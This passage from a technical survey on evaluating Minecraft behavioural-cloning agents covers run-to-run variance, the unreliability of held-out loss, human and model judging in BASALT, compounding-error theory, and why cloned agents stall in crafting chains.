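4. Make a different edit of similar size, such as a small change to the leaves. Yue and colleagues found that two ways of resizing an image, which looked identical to people, contributed to a gap between training and play. If the harmless edit changes the action as much as the cracks do, the test says nothing about cracks.
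5. Let the agent play with and without the cue, and count how often it starts and stops each action. Compare the counts with those of human players.

In a hypothetical example, the policy gives "attack" a probability of 0.95 for a cracked trunk, 0.10 for an intact trunk and 0.80 for cracked grass. The formula from the toy problem gives ln 0.10 − ln 0.80, or about −2.1. The negative value means that the policy relies more on the cracks than on the trunk when choosing whether to attack, so this agent would rarely start on a new tree.

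The agent is sometimes right to change its action after an edit. If the edit removes the pickaxe from its hand, for example, a sensible player would also stop mining. So someone who knows the game should decide what a player would do in each altered scene before the team looks at the policy's output. To test an agent that receives its past actions as input, the team can keep the images the same and replace "attack" with "no attack" in those past actions. If the images show a half-broken log, the agent should keep attacking it, as a player would.

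## Training runs, checkpoints and human judges

Training a policy produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved along the way. Researchers have to choose one and decide whether it plays better than an agent trained another way. Low loss is weak evidence of good play, so both decisions depend on letting the agents play. But scores vary so much between games and between training runs that a few dozen games are rarely enough to make either decision reliably.

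### Six runs of the same program

Kanervisto and colleagues chose behavioural cloning for the 2019 diamond competition partly because they expected it to give similar results every time. To check, they ran their final training program six times and tested checkpoints from each run in 200 games apiece. The average reward fluctuated during training and did not steadily improve after two million updates of the network's parameters. Stopping at the right moment could raise the average from 9.5 to 13.1, an increase of 38 per cent. The fluctuations remained when they gradually lowered the learning rate to zero.

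Some of this variation is luck. Rewards in single games had a standard deviation of 10 to 16 points. With a standard deviation of 13, an average over 200 games has a standard error of 13/√200, or about 0.9 points. Most differences between consecutive tests were not statistically significant. The rise from 9.5 to 13.1 was, but the researchers seem to have picked it out after seeing the curves. If 20 equally good checkpoints each played 200 games, the best and worst averages would typically differ by about 3.4 points through luck alone.

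The same problem inflates any score taken from the best of several checkpoints. Amiranashvili and colleagues saved eight checkpoints per run, tested each in 100 episodes, and used the best average as the run's score. They then averaged the scores of three runs. If all eight checkpoints were equally good and episode scores had a standard deviation of 13 points, the best average would be about 1.9 points too high. Testing the chosen checkpoint again in new episodes removes this error.

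Kanervisto and colleagues suspected that the order of the training examples was one cause. The competition's software read each recording from beginning to end, so a batch contained many nearly identical moments. The team put 500,000 examples at a time into a pool, called a replay buffer, and drew each batch from it at random. Over the last tenth of training, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.0281, compared with 0.1136 for a pool of 10,000. The average loss barely changed (1.505 and 1.544), and doubling the larger pool did not make the loss any steadier.

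The large pool made the loss steadier, but play still varied across the six runs, all of which used it. On the organisers' servers, the team's first-round agent, which had no such pool, scored 21.7, higher than the final agent's 17.9. Each score is a single result from 100 games, so the difference doesn't show that the pool did harm. The team's own tests gave much lower scores than the servers did, and the team never found out why. Other competitors told them they had seen the same gap, so scores from different machines may not be comparable.

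### Error on recordings kept out of training

The usual safeguard in machine learning, measuring loss on recordings the policy has not seen, has proved unreliable in Minecraft. This held-out loss rose while agents kept improving. Amiranashvili and colleagues also found that runs with nearly identical losses produced checkpoints that played differently, and that neither training loss nor held-out loss predicted which would play well.

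Kripner and Straka (2026) have since tested the question with many more trials. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, they trained a robot arm to move a chess king between named squares and gave each model 1,000 attempts in simulation. With 100 demonstrations, held-out loss was lowest after about 2,000 updates, at which point the arm never succeeded. By the end of training the loss had more than doubled, but the arm succeeded 10 per cent of the time. The average error of the predicted movements fell steadily, but it could not be used to tell good models from bad, because five models with errors of 22 to 24 millimetres had success rates from 8 to 48 per cent.

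They also found that a checkpoint from the middle of a run can look much worse than it is. One model succeeded in 29 per cent of attempts, but in 60 per cent after they trained it briefly while lowering the learning rate to zero. Comparing one team's unfinished checkpoint with another team's finished one would therefore be misleading. Lowering the rate is worth doing before any comparison, although it did not remove the jumps in Kanervisto and colleagues' Minecraft runs.

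In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) compared 82 checkpoints' error on held-out demonstrations with their success in a total of 930 attempts to put a ball in a basket with a real robot arm. Policies with lower error tended to succeed more often, but only because both measures improved with the number of demonstrations. Among policies of the same type trained on the same demonstrations, error did not predict which would succeed more often. The type of policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts.

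In 96 per cent of that type's attempts, the arm never left its resting position. A held-out demonstration cannot contain this failure, because the person always moved eventually. The demonstrations also began with a short pause, which a policy that stands still predicts perfectly. When Cowling removed these pauses from the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, while held-out error rose slightly. A Minecraft clone that stands still by repeating no-ops could look good on held-out recordings for the same reason.

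Cowling tested one task on one arm, and part of the freezing was due to the light being dimmer than in the recordings. He also found that error was informative about success once the arm had started moving. For one type of policy, the rank correlation between the two was then −0.81, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with more success. The loss of a diffusion policy can be misleading, because it measures how well the network removes noise. On held-out recordings, that loss rose to as much as five times its early value while the actions became more accurate.

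Error tracks success more closely when it is measured only at the moments that decide the outcome. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to mark the stretches of each demonstration that need precision, such as a grasp, then measured error only there, allowing for small differences in timing. Over 27 simulated robot policies, the rank correlation between error and success strengthened from −0.61 to −0.87. Among five policies trained on different amounts of data, ordinary error ranked them almost backwards, with a correlation of +0.90, while the new measure gave −0.70.

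A Minecraft version could score only the ticks around crafting an item or placing a block. It would still fail to detect an agent that crafts correctly in recorded situations but never reaches those situations in its own play.

Cloning loss does predict performance in some comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023) reports that in Atari games and NetHack, a dungeon game, models with lower cloning loss generally earned more reward. The models had different computing budgets, and each had about the best size and amount of data for its budget. Huang and colleagues found that ordinary error correctly ranked five checkpoints from different points in training. Loss can therefore track large improvements, but a team cannot rely on it to choose between similar checkpoints, repeated runs or different designs.

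### Judging tasks that have no reward

In BASALT, human judges compare agents in pairs, and their verdicts determine the ratings. Frequent draws make this slow and expensive, because a draw between two poor agents gives little information about which is better. In 2021 the organisers hired a small group of contractors as judges, and 80 per cent of the verdicts were draws. Shah and colleagues write that judging the same agents again might have changed the order of the top three. The public leaderboard during the competition used even fewer verdicts, and its order was completely different from the final one.

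For 2022, the organisers recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each judge needed over 10,000 accepted tasks and had to pass a Minecraft quiz. Judges also had to justify every verdict in at least 100 characters, which helped the organisers find and remove 417 careless answers. Milani and colleagues report the following draw rates for the remaining 3,049 verdicts from 65 people.

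| Task | Verdicts | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 722 | 28% |
| Make a waterfall | 682 | 31% |
| Pen animals | 914 | 44% |
| Build a village house | 731 | 44% |

The drop in the draw rate from 80 per cent has several possible causes. The agents had improved, the judges were different people, and the judges had to give reasons. The 2022 comparisons also included two skilled human players and a random agent, whose matches were probably easier to call. The organisers acknowledge that the change of judges may explain the drop, so the lower draw rate does not measure how much the agents improved.

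### The plain baseline against the field

Each year the organisers entered a baseline trained by ordinary behavioural cloning. These are its average scores over the four tasks, alongside the other reference points.

| Agent | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.21 | −0.32 |
| Random agent | not rated | −1.35 |
| Human players | not rated | 2.17 and 2.43 |

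Scores are relative to the agents judged that year, so the two columns cannot be compared. The baseline did not get worse in 2022. It started from VPT that year and could already navigate, but so could its competitors. The zero points probably differ too. The ten entries and the baseline average almost exactly zero in 2021, while the 11 teams on the 2022 leaderboard average −0.12, which suggests that the 2022 mean included the high human ratings.

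Comparisons within 2022 are safer. The baseline scored about 1.0 above the random agent and 2.5 below the weaker human. Its lead over the random agent was largest in the cave task (1.4), which mostly requires walking well, and smallest in the house task (0.7), which also requires building.

### What the judges' reasons reveal

Milani and colleagues released the 3,049 verdicts in BEDD, along with the videos. Each verdict includes the judge's written reason and answers to specific questions, such as whether the agent entered a cave or harmed the village. The judging took 273 hours and cost nearly $15,000, or about $5 per usable verdict. Other researchers can compare a new agent with the 17 in the collection without paying for those matches again.

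The paper prints one randomly chosen reason for each task, and all four describe recognisable failures. In the cave task, one agent explored while the other "went AFK" (away from keyboard). In the waterfall task, one agent could not climb a mountainside, and the other moved around well but never finished. In the pen task, one agent did nothing. In the house task, the better agent built a house from the wrong type of block. Four comments cannot show how common each failure is, but they give details that a verdict of "left" or "right" omits.

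The specific questions help locate faults. The winning agent of 2022 made waterfalls about as often as the human players, but chose worse places for them and took worse pictures. In the cave task it searched sensible areas but often failed to find a cave, so Milani and colleagues suspect that its cave detector is at fault. They also recommend checking the answers about the random agent, which should do badly on everything except avoiding harm, because an agent that stands still never damages a village.

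The tone of the written reasons is much less useful. A sentiment classifier labelled 65 per cent of the reasons in the baseline's matches as positive, and 63 per cent in the random agent's. The difference was not significant, although the baseline had a far higher rating. A judge's comment covers both agents, so praise for the winner probably raises the loser's figure too.

### Newer tests for Minecraft agents

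Four tasks cover little of the game, and human judging is slow. In *MCU*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) complain that researchers test each new Minecraft agent on a different set of tasks. They collected 3,452 short tasks and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read text and images, to set up a starting situation for each one, write the marking criteria, and score frames from a video of the agent on six aspects of its play. GPT-4o's judgements agreed with human ratings 91.5 per cent of the time and cost about an eighth as much.

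That figure may not carry over to other agents and tasks. *BrowserArena* (2025) had people and models compare agents that use websites. GPT-4o agreed with the human verdict 68 per cent of the time, and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, 58 per cent. GPT-4o's agreement rose to 79 per cent when it read only the log of the agent's actions, without moving images. Although the test covered just 25 tasks and websites look very different from Minecraft, the results are a good reason to check a model judge against people before trusting it. A judge that sees only some frames may also miss an event as short as pressing Escape.

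Short tasks can also overstate how well a cloned agent would do in a full game. Zheng and colleagues often give the agent the tools it needs. Their diamond-mining test, for example, starts with an iron pickaxe in the inventory, so an agent could pass it yet never make a pickaxe in a full game.

*OpenHA* (2025) tests agents on more than 800 hand-checked tasks, all in worlds and starting places absent from the training data, which guards against agents scoring well by memorising terrain. *MineExplorer* (2026) argues that Minecraft tests in general depend on knowledge of Minecraft, so a high score may be weak evidence of ability outside the game. That matters less to a team that only wants an agent to play Minecraft well.

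### An evaluation protocol

The following procedure combines these lessons:

1. **Fix the rules first.** Before training, choose the tasks, the time limit, the number of games and the method for picking a checkpoint. Set aside two groups of world seeds, one for picking checkpoints and one for the final test. BEDD lists 11 test seeds per task for BASALT.
2. **Repeat the training.** Train every version of the agent at least three times, draw batches from a well-mixed pool, and lower the learning rate to zero before testing. Use the loss to spot broken runs.
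3. **Pick by play.** Choose a checkpoint from each run on the first group of worlds, then test it on the second. Report every run, including the bad ones.
4. **Play enough games.** For a success rate near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 20 points with 25 games, 10 with 100 and 5 with 400. Extra games cannot replace extra runs. If three runs average 9, 11 and 13 points, the standard error of their mean is about 1.2, however many games each one played.
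5. **Include reference players.** Put a skilled human, a random agent and a plain clone in the same worlds, with the same controls and time limit. Without the human, a team cannot tell a weak agent from an impossible world.
6. **Check the judges.** For tasks without a reward, show pairs from the same world, hide which agent is which, and ask for reasons. Mix in some pairs of a human and a random agent, which any careful judge should get right. Use a model as judge only after measuring how often it agrees with people on videos of the same task.
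7. **Label every failure.** Cowling recommends reporting how often the agent starts, and how often it succeeds once it has started. In Minecraft a longer list is useful, with rules that two people can apply in the same way. The time limits below are only suggestions.

| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Never started | Stays at the starting point for the first 30 seconds |
| Stuck | Presses movement keys for 30 seconds without getting anywhere |
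| Missed a step | Has the materials for the next step but does not take it before time runs out |
| Wandered | Keeps moving but makes no progress until time runs out |
| Spoiled its work | Completes part of the task, then damages it |
| Ended too early | Signals that it has finished before the task is done |
| Never ended | Completes the task but does not signal |
| Died | Dies before finishing |

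An episode can fit more than one label, so the team should record the first one that applied. Two people should label the same 50 videos separately before anyone labels the rest. If they often disagree, the rules need to be more exact.

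## What happens when the agent leaves familiar ground

One small mistake, such as stepping off the edge of a pit, can lead a cloned agent into situations missing from its recordings and waste the rest of the episode. Distribution shift is the gap between the recorded situations and those the agent meets in its own play. Compounding error is the way one mistake makes further mistakes more likely.

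### Why the cost can grow with the square of the length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of compounding errors can grow with the square of a task's length. Suppose a task lasts T ticks, and each tick costs between 0 (well spent) and 1 (wasted). The expert always takes the same action in the same situation. In situations that the expert reaches, the agent chooses a different action with probability ε. The argument then runs as follows:

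1. Until its first mistake, the agent does exactly what the expert would do, so it meets only familiar situations. The chance that its first mistake falls on any particular tick is therefore at most ε.
2. After that mistake, the training error gives no information about how the agent will behave. At worst it wastes every remaining tick, which is at most T.
3. Each tick therefore adds at most ε × T to the expected cost.
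4. Adding this up over T ticks gives

J(agent) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of an episode. If mistakes had no effect on later ticks, the extra cost would be only Tε. Counting just the ticks that remain after the mistake roughly halves the bound, but doubling the length of the task still quadruples it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that on some tasks the cost really does grow this fast.

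Ross and colleagues also prove a milder bound of uTε, where T is the number of steps in the episode, u is the most that one mistake can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards, and ε is the error rate in the situations the agent itself reaches. A stray turn of the camera loses the agent a few ticks, while a fall into lava loses it the rest of the episode. Plain cloning does not control the error rate in the situations the agent reaches, so they proposed DAgger, in which the expert labels those situations.

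### One error in a thousand decisions

Suppose a Minecraft agent makes one error per 1,000 decisions. A three-minute search for a cave takes 3,600 decisions if the agent acts on every tick, so its chance of making no errors is 0.999 to the power of 3,600, or 2.7 per cent. If it chooses an action only every fourth tick, as Kanervisto and colleagues' agent did, it makes 900 decisions and the chance rises to 41 per cent.

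| Task | Ticks | No errors, deciding every tick | No errors, deciding every fourth tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 3,600 | 2.7% | 41% |
| Make a waterfall, or pen animals | 6,000 | 0.2% | 22% |
| Build a village house | 14,400 | under 0.001% | 2.7% |
| Obtain a diamond | 18,000 | under 0.001% | 1.1% |

The gain is real only if the agent errs no more often per decision, and each wrong choice now lasts four ticks.

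For the cave task, where an episode lasts T = 3,600 ticks, an error rate of ε = 0.001 per tick gives a bound of T²ε = 12,960 wasted ticks. An agent can't waste more than T ticks, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/T. That means fewer than one error in 3,600 ticks for the cave task and fewer than one in 18,000 for a diamond.

Real agents are nowhere near these limits. OpenAI's labelling model got about one key press in ten wrong, even though it could see later frames. A policy that cannot see them probably differs from the player more often. Cloned agents still find some caves, so most of these differences must be harmless.

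### When longer tasks need not be harder

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead ask how far the agent falls short of the expert after training on n demonstrations. If training simply counts wrong predictions, the standard analysis gives a shortfall of up to about

R × T × ln|Π| / n

where R is the largest total reward an episode can give and |Π| is the number of different policies the network could represent. For training with the log loss, which most Minecraft agents use, they prove a limit without the factor T. With probability 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most

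8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

The older analysis combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. With few demonstrations, average error can stay high when errors are concentrated in a few episodes, but compounding does most damage when they are scattered across many. Suppose an agent errs on one tick in 1,000 over episodes of 3,600 ticks. If the errors are scattered, 97 per cent of episodes contain at least one, and compounding could ruin nearly all of them. If the agent instead errs on every tick of one episode in 1,000, the average is the same but the other 999 episodes are flawless.

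Minimising the log loss helps because it fits whole recorded episodes, not just separate ticks. Foster and colleagues use the fact that the chance of the agent and a deterministic expert disagreeing at least once in an episode is the same whichever of them is playing, because their episodes are identical up to the first disagreement. Fitting the expert's episodes therefore also limits how often the agent departs from the expert's behaviour when it plays.

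Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. The shortfall did not grow with episode length in a simulated walking task or the Atari game Beamrider, but it did in a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings required a more complex policy. In every test, the expert was a neural network and the imitator had the same design, so the imitator could in principle match it exactly, which is not guaranteed when a network copies people.

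### Whether Minecraft meets the assumptions

| Assumption | Does it hold in Minecraft? |
|---|---|
| Training minimises the log loss | Yes for agents that choose from a list of actions, no for those that predict a camera angle with squared error |
| The same network acts on every tick | Yes |
| The total reward has a fixed maximum | Yes: an agent either finds a cave or does not, and the diamond rewards add up to 1,571 |
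| The expert always acts the same way in the same situation | No, because players differ |
| The network can represent the expert's policy | Doubtful, because players hear sounds, remember terrain and aim more finely |

Differences between players slow learning down. When the expert's actions vary, Foster and colleagues' limit on the shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving the shortfall can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If the maximum reward is fixed, the length of the episode still does not affect the limit.

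The problem is more serious when the network cannot represent the players' policy. If the best available policy errs at a rate ε, the guarantee for training that counts wrong predictions contains the term R × T × ε, so the bound again grows with episode length. Training with the log loss avoids this growth only under a stricter condition on how closely the network can match whole episodes. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) reports that a learner can avoid the growth in principle, but that there is a fundamental limit to how much any efficient algorithm can reduce it.

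The newer bound is also too loose to give a usable number for Minecraft. If each of VPT's half a billion parameters can take 65,536 values, ln|Π| is about 5.5 billion. With the 5,466 cave demonstrations, the bound guarantees only that the shortfall is at most about eight million times the largest possible reward. Finer measures of a network's complexity would lower that figure, but the theory is more useful for showing how the shortfall changes with episode length than for predicting its size.

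Foster and colleagues also compare the agent with the players as recorded, slips included. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, ask how many recordings an agent needs to match what the expert would have done without slips. If a random action replaces the expert's on a share η of ticks, the number grows in proportion to

(1 − η)^−(T+2)

For a cave episode with η = 0.001, the factor is 37, which is also roughly how many recordings a team would need to expect one with no slips. With η = 0.01, the factor is about 5 quadrillion. These figures assume the worst case, in which any slip may matter, but a stray jump in Minecraft rarely does. The experiments used arithmetic and language models, so they do not show how much noisy recordings harm a Minecraft agent.

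### Camera angles and exponential growth

Errors can compound much faster when actions are continuous, like the angle of a turn. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the agent's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is smooth and predictable and the system damps small disturbances by itself.

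The proof uses two systems that look alike in the recordings, each with its own expert. Either system would stabilise if left alone, and each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. A learner that imitates the experts closely but has no information about which system it controls will destabilise one of them. In a simulation built this way, the cloned policies performed worse than a controller that did nothing.

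Simchowitz and colleagues found that diffusion policies reduced the error, and that executing four or eight predicted actions at a time reduced it further. Both designs are usually justified as ways to keep different human strategies apart, but here there was only one strategy to copy. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also studies executing actions in chunks, as well as recording more varied demonstrations.

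Most Minecraft agents choose keys and camera steps from a list, so the exponential result does not apply to them directly. Cao and Xie (2026) prove in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the harm from rounding actions to such a list grows only polynomially with episode length if the system is stable and the policy is smooth, meaning that it acts similarly in similar situations.

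Neither stability nor smoothness holds everywhere in Minecraft. In the strongest form of stability considered, the effect of an early difference fades away, but a player who turns one degree too far keeps facing the wrong way until they correct it. After 100 blocks, they are 1.7 blocks off course. Good play is not always smooth, because a player one step from a cliff has to act differently from a player three steps away.

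The analysis also gives a reason to prefer fixed camera bins to learned groups of actions, such as the k-means clusters that several diamond teams used. Learned groups can fit the recordings closely on average and still make the policy less smooth, which can lead to large losses in play.

### Water, pits, walls and menus

The harm a mistake does depends on how quickly the agent recovers. In a simple model, an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of going off course on each tick, then a fixed chance of returning on each later tick. The table shows how much of a 3,600-tick episode it spends off course.

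| Chance of recovering on each tick | Average time to recover | Share of the episode off course |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.5 seconds | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 5 seconds | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 seconds | 43% |
| None | Never | 73% |

The error rate is the same in every row. The third row matches an example by Kääriäinen that Ross and colleagues cite to show that the quadratic bound is tight. In that row, the agent gets about 1,551 ticks wrong, compared with 3.6 if each error affected only its own tick.

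Minecraft has many places that are easy to enter and hard to leave. The evidence that cloned agents get stuck in them is mostly anecdotal.

| Place | Why an agent may stay there | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Swimming up means holding the jump key for many ticks, and an agent that samples a new action every tick keeps letting go | The account by Shah and colleagues of how memory helped obsidian's agent to swim; no count |
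| Pit | A player cannot jump out of a hole two blocks deep, and has to dig steps or stack blocks underfoot | Amiranashvili and colleagues saw failed agents stuck underground without materials; no count |
| Wall or steep slope | Walking into a wall leaves the image almost unchanged, so the policy tends to repeat its choice | A BASALT judge's comment on one agent that could not climb a mountainside |
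| Menu | In the 2022 interface, the movement keys do not move the player while a menu is open, and recorded players usually opened one in order to use it | No documented case here; the risk follows from the controls |

A team can measure recovery by starting its agent in each of these positions, say 50 times, and timing each escape. An agent with a one in 1,000 chance of escaping per tick would get out within a minute in 70 per cent of trials, so counting escapes alone would overstate its ability to recover. A person should also try each position with the same controls, in case some have no way out.

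### Altering the recorded images

Image augmentation makes small random changes to the recorded images during training, usually without changing the player's actions, to make the policy less sensitive to details such as lighting. This was relevant to the 2019 diamond competition, where the final used textures the teams had never seen.

Kanervisto and colleagues multiplied the colours by a random factor, made the whole image lighter or darker, and added random noise to each pixel. They also mirrored half the images, along with the matching actions. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, they began with these settings and later weakened them:

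| Change | Strong setting | Weaker setting |
|---|---|---|
| Colour multiplier | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| Brightness shift | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| Pixel noise (standard deviation) | 0.02 | 0.005 |

Before noise was added, the strong settings could shift a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 to anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65, and the weaker ones to anywhere from 0.47 to 0.53. People could see the strong changes but could still make out everything in the image. The weaker changes were hard to notice without a side-by-side comparison.

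The weaker settings consistently gave better results during the competition. When the team later repeated its final training with the strong settings, the agent scored 6.0, well below its usual results. The team also tried every combination of the changes. Changing only the brightness scored 11.5, and every other combination scored under 8. Scores from the same program could vary between 9.5 and 13.1 depending on when training stopped, so the 11.5 does not show that changing the brightness helps.

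Kanervisto and colleagues do not explain why the strong settings did harm. One possibility is that the added noise hid distant trees, which in a 64×64 image are only a few pixels slightly different in colour from the grass.

Even well-chosen colour changes address only part of the problem. Training on a darker picture of a meadow can help the agent cross a darker meadow, but it does not teach the agent to climb out of a pit. To teach recovery, an altered example would have to pair a different view with the action that corrects it, such as an image shifted to one side with a turn back. Team Obsidian shifted its images sideways at random, but Shah and colleagues do not say whether the team corrected the actions to match or tested the shifts on their own.

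### Learning from the agent's own play

Obsidian, second in BASALT 2021, let its agent visit unfamiliar places during training. The team used IQ-Learn, a method that Divyansh Garg and colleagues published that year, which needs no human input beyond the demonstrations. The network gives each action a in a situation s a score, Q(s, a), that takes later consequences into account. The policy favours actions with high scores:

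π(a | s) = e^Q(s,a) / e^V(s), where V(s) = ln Σₐ e^Q(s,a)

V(s) measures how good the situation is overall. If jumping has a score of 2 and standing still has a score of 0, the agent jumps 88 per cent of the time. The scores also imply a reward for each step,

r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

where s′ is the next situation and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives less weight to the distant future. Training repeats three steps:

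1. The agent plays, and the program stores what it saw and did.
2. The program draws a batch that mixes the agent's steps with steps from the demonstrations.
3. It adjusts the scores so that the implied reward of the players' steps rises relative to that of the agent's steps.

Plain cloning learns only which action a player took in a recorded situation. IQ-Learn also accounts for where an action leads. Suppose the agent falls into a pond that no recorded player entered. If it reaches the bank, its situation again resembles the recordings, where the estimated value V is high. Training then assigns some of that value to the swimming that led there. The agent can therefore learn to recover without a human example, provided it first escapes by chance.

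These are obsidian's scores in 2021, on the scale where zero is the average entry:

| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| obsidian | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.21 |

Obsidian had the best cave score of any entry, although Shah and colleagues write that even the top agents found caves far less often than people do. The ratings are uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 each, so the gap of 1.33 in the cave task is about 1.3 standard errors. The gap of 0.82 in the average is about 1.7 standard errors if the errors on the four tasks are independent. Obsidian also used memory, removed no-ops and restricted when the agent could end an episode, so the scores can't be used to tell how much IQ-Learn contributed.

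NotYourRL, which came third that year, had less success using its agent's own play for training. The team trained a second network to predict which of two short clips was better, and planned to use its predictions as a reward. It had no time to collect human judgements, so a program labelled the clips by fixed rules. Human clips ranked above the agent's, the agent's above those of a random policy, and later clips above earlier ones. The network predicted the preferred clip more than 80 per cent of the time in all four tasks, but training on its reward did not visibly improve the agent. The network may have been able to tell a person's play from an agent's without learning what makes a good waterfall. The team submitted the version trained by imitation alone.

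### More varied recordings and world models

Noise injection disturbs the player's controls during recording, so the demonstrations include recoveries from small mistakes. Simchowitz and colleagues support the idea with a proof that plain cloning avoids severe compounding of errors if the expert keeps the system steady and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. Their result also supports keeping weaker players' recordings when those show recoveries. However, noise can't be injected into an existing recording, because the player's response to it is missing. Adding random turns while a trained agent plays, as Amiranashvili and colleagues did, may free it from an obstacle but does not teach it how to get past one.

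A world model is a network that predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. An agent could use it to practise recovering without running the game. Cao and Xie prove that adding a model of the environment can improve their guarantee for rounded actions and remove the need for a smooth policy, but this is a mathematical result, not a test in Minecraft. Human recordings would contain few views from inside a pit, so a world model trained only on them could be least reliable where the agent most needs practice.

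## Why cloned agents stall on the way to a diamond

To get a diamond, an agent must first collect or craft eleven other items, most of them in a fixed order. Cloned agents in the diamond competitions usually got no further than a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe or a stone pickaxe. One reason is that the agent's overall chance of success is the product of its chances at each step, so it shrinks as the steps add up. Another is that several steps depend on a command that players give on only one tick in thousands.

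### Chances multiply along the chain

Suppose an agent completes each of the twelve steps 80 per cent of the time. Its chance of reaching a diamond is then 0.8 to the power of 12, or about 7 per cent.

| Success at each step | Chance of a diamond |
|---|---|
| 80% | 7% |
| 90% | 28% |
| 95% | 54% |
| 99% | 89% |

Halving the failure rate at each step from 20 to 10 per cent makes a diamond four times as likely, so steady progress on the steps can look like a sudden improvement in how often agents get diamonds.

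Real agents are much worse at some steps than at others. If an agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time at eleven steps but only 20 per cent at the twelfth, it obtains a diamond in 11 per cent of episodes. Making the other eleven steps perfect would raise this to 20 per cent, while improving the weak step to 95 per cent would raise it to 54 per cent.

An agent can also retry a step until time runs out. If it gives the right command with probability p at each decision, its chance of giving it at least once in N decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is one in 1,000, the chance is 63 per cent after 1,000 decisions, which take over three minutes if the agent decides every four ticks. An agent with a low p may therefore still complete the step, but the wait leaves less time for later steps.

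The chain also helps explain why scores fluctuate during training. Amiranashvili and colleagues point out that in image classification a few wrong answers barely affect the average. In Minecraft, a small change in the network can cause a poor action at an essential early step, and the agent then never reaches the later situations it would have handled well.

### One tick in ten thousand

Kanervisto and colleagues counted how often players used each control in the diamond recordings:

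| Control | Not used | Each option |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 49.16% | 50.84% |
| Place an item | 99.52% | 0.02% to 0.21% |
| Craft by hand | 99.93% | 0.01% to 0.03% |
| Craft at a table | 99.96% | 0.01% or less |
| Smelt | 99.99% | 0.01% or less |

The command to craft a wooden pickaxe appears on about 0.01 per cent of ticks, or about once every eight minutes of play. The team trained its network on 2.3 million batches of 32 examples, in 25 passes through the data. At 0.01 per cent, about 7,400 of those examples contained the command, but only about 300 of them were different.

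The behavioural cloning loss barely depends on whether the network learns when to use a command such as crafting a pickaxe. If a policy gives the command a probability of 0.0001 on every tick, regardless of the situation, the average loss rises by only about 0.001. The team's average loss at the end of training was 1.505, and its random variation was many times larger than 0.001, so a policy could learn exactly when to craft a pickaxe, or forget it entirely, without a visible change in the loss.

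A cloned agent can still learn to use a rare command if the situation makes the right choice obvious. For example, a player with planks and sticks at a crafting table will often make a pickaxe at once. Kanervisto and colleagues connected the inventory directly to the network's outputs so that the network could learn such rules, like always turning logs into planks. To check whether it had learned them, they needed the probability the policy gave each command at moments when that command was possible.

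### Tables that agents made but did not place

The team had three trained agents play 20 games and recorded the probabilities they gave to each command, leaving out moments when the agent lacked the materials. Some rare commands caused no trouble, such as crafting a wooden pickaxe, which makes up only 0.01 per cent of the recordings but consistently received a probability above 50 per cent. The agents were less certain about crafting a table and placing it. For both commands, 99 per cent of the probabilities were below 60 per cent, and none was above 80 per cent.

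The researchers watched the games and saw that the agents reliably gathered wood and made a crafting table but rarely placed it, even when they needed it to make anything else. The published probabilities do not fully explain this. An agent that gave "place the table" a 5 per cent probability at each step would place it within 12 seconds in 95 per cent of cases. The agents must have given it a far lower probability most of the time, or assigned that probability at moments when they could not use the table.

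One possible reason is that the inventory alone does not show when to place a table. Players can turn logs into planks anywhere, but they may carry a table until they have enough wood or find a good spot. The agent saw only the current image and inventory, so it could not tell how long it had been carrying the table. It also had to stay beside the table long enough to craft the pickaxe. In their report on the 2021 competition, Kanervisto and colleagues list the full sequence as making the table, placing it, looking towards it and then giving the crafting command.

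The team then replaced the agents' crafting decisions with hand-written ones. The three agents' average scores rose by 30, 37 and 92 per cent, all statistically significant increases. The agent that gained most reached 291 points, the cumulative score for getting as far as an iron ingot, in three of its 200 games. So with a script handling the crafting, the rest of its policy could sometimes get it much further along the chain.

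Agents still plateaued with the scripts. The team's unaided agents averaged about 10 points on its own machines, so even a gain of 92 per cent would leave an average of roughly 20, close to the total for a wooden pickaxe. The gains also varied widely, from 30 to 92 per cent, across three agents trained by the same program. The team's two competition entries differed similarly. In the first round, half the games that produced a crafting table also produced a wooden pickaxe, compared with a fifth in the second. Once it had a wooden pickaxe, the second agent more reliably obtained stone and a stone pickaxe, but it still scored lower.

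### Giving rare ticks more weight

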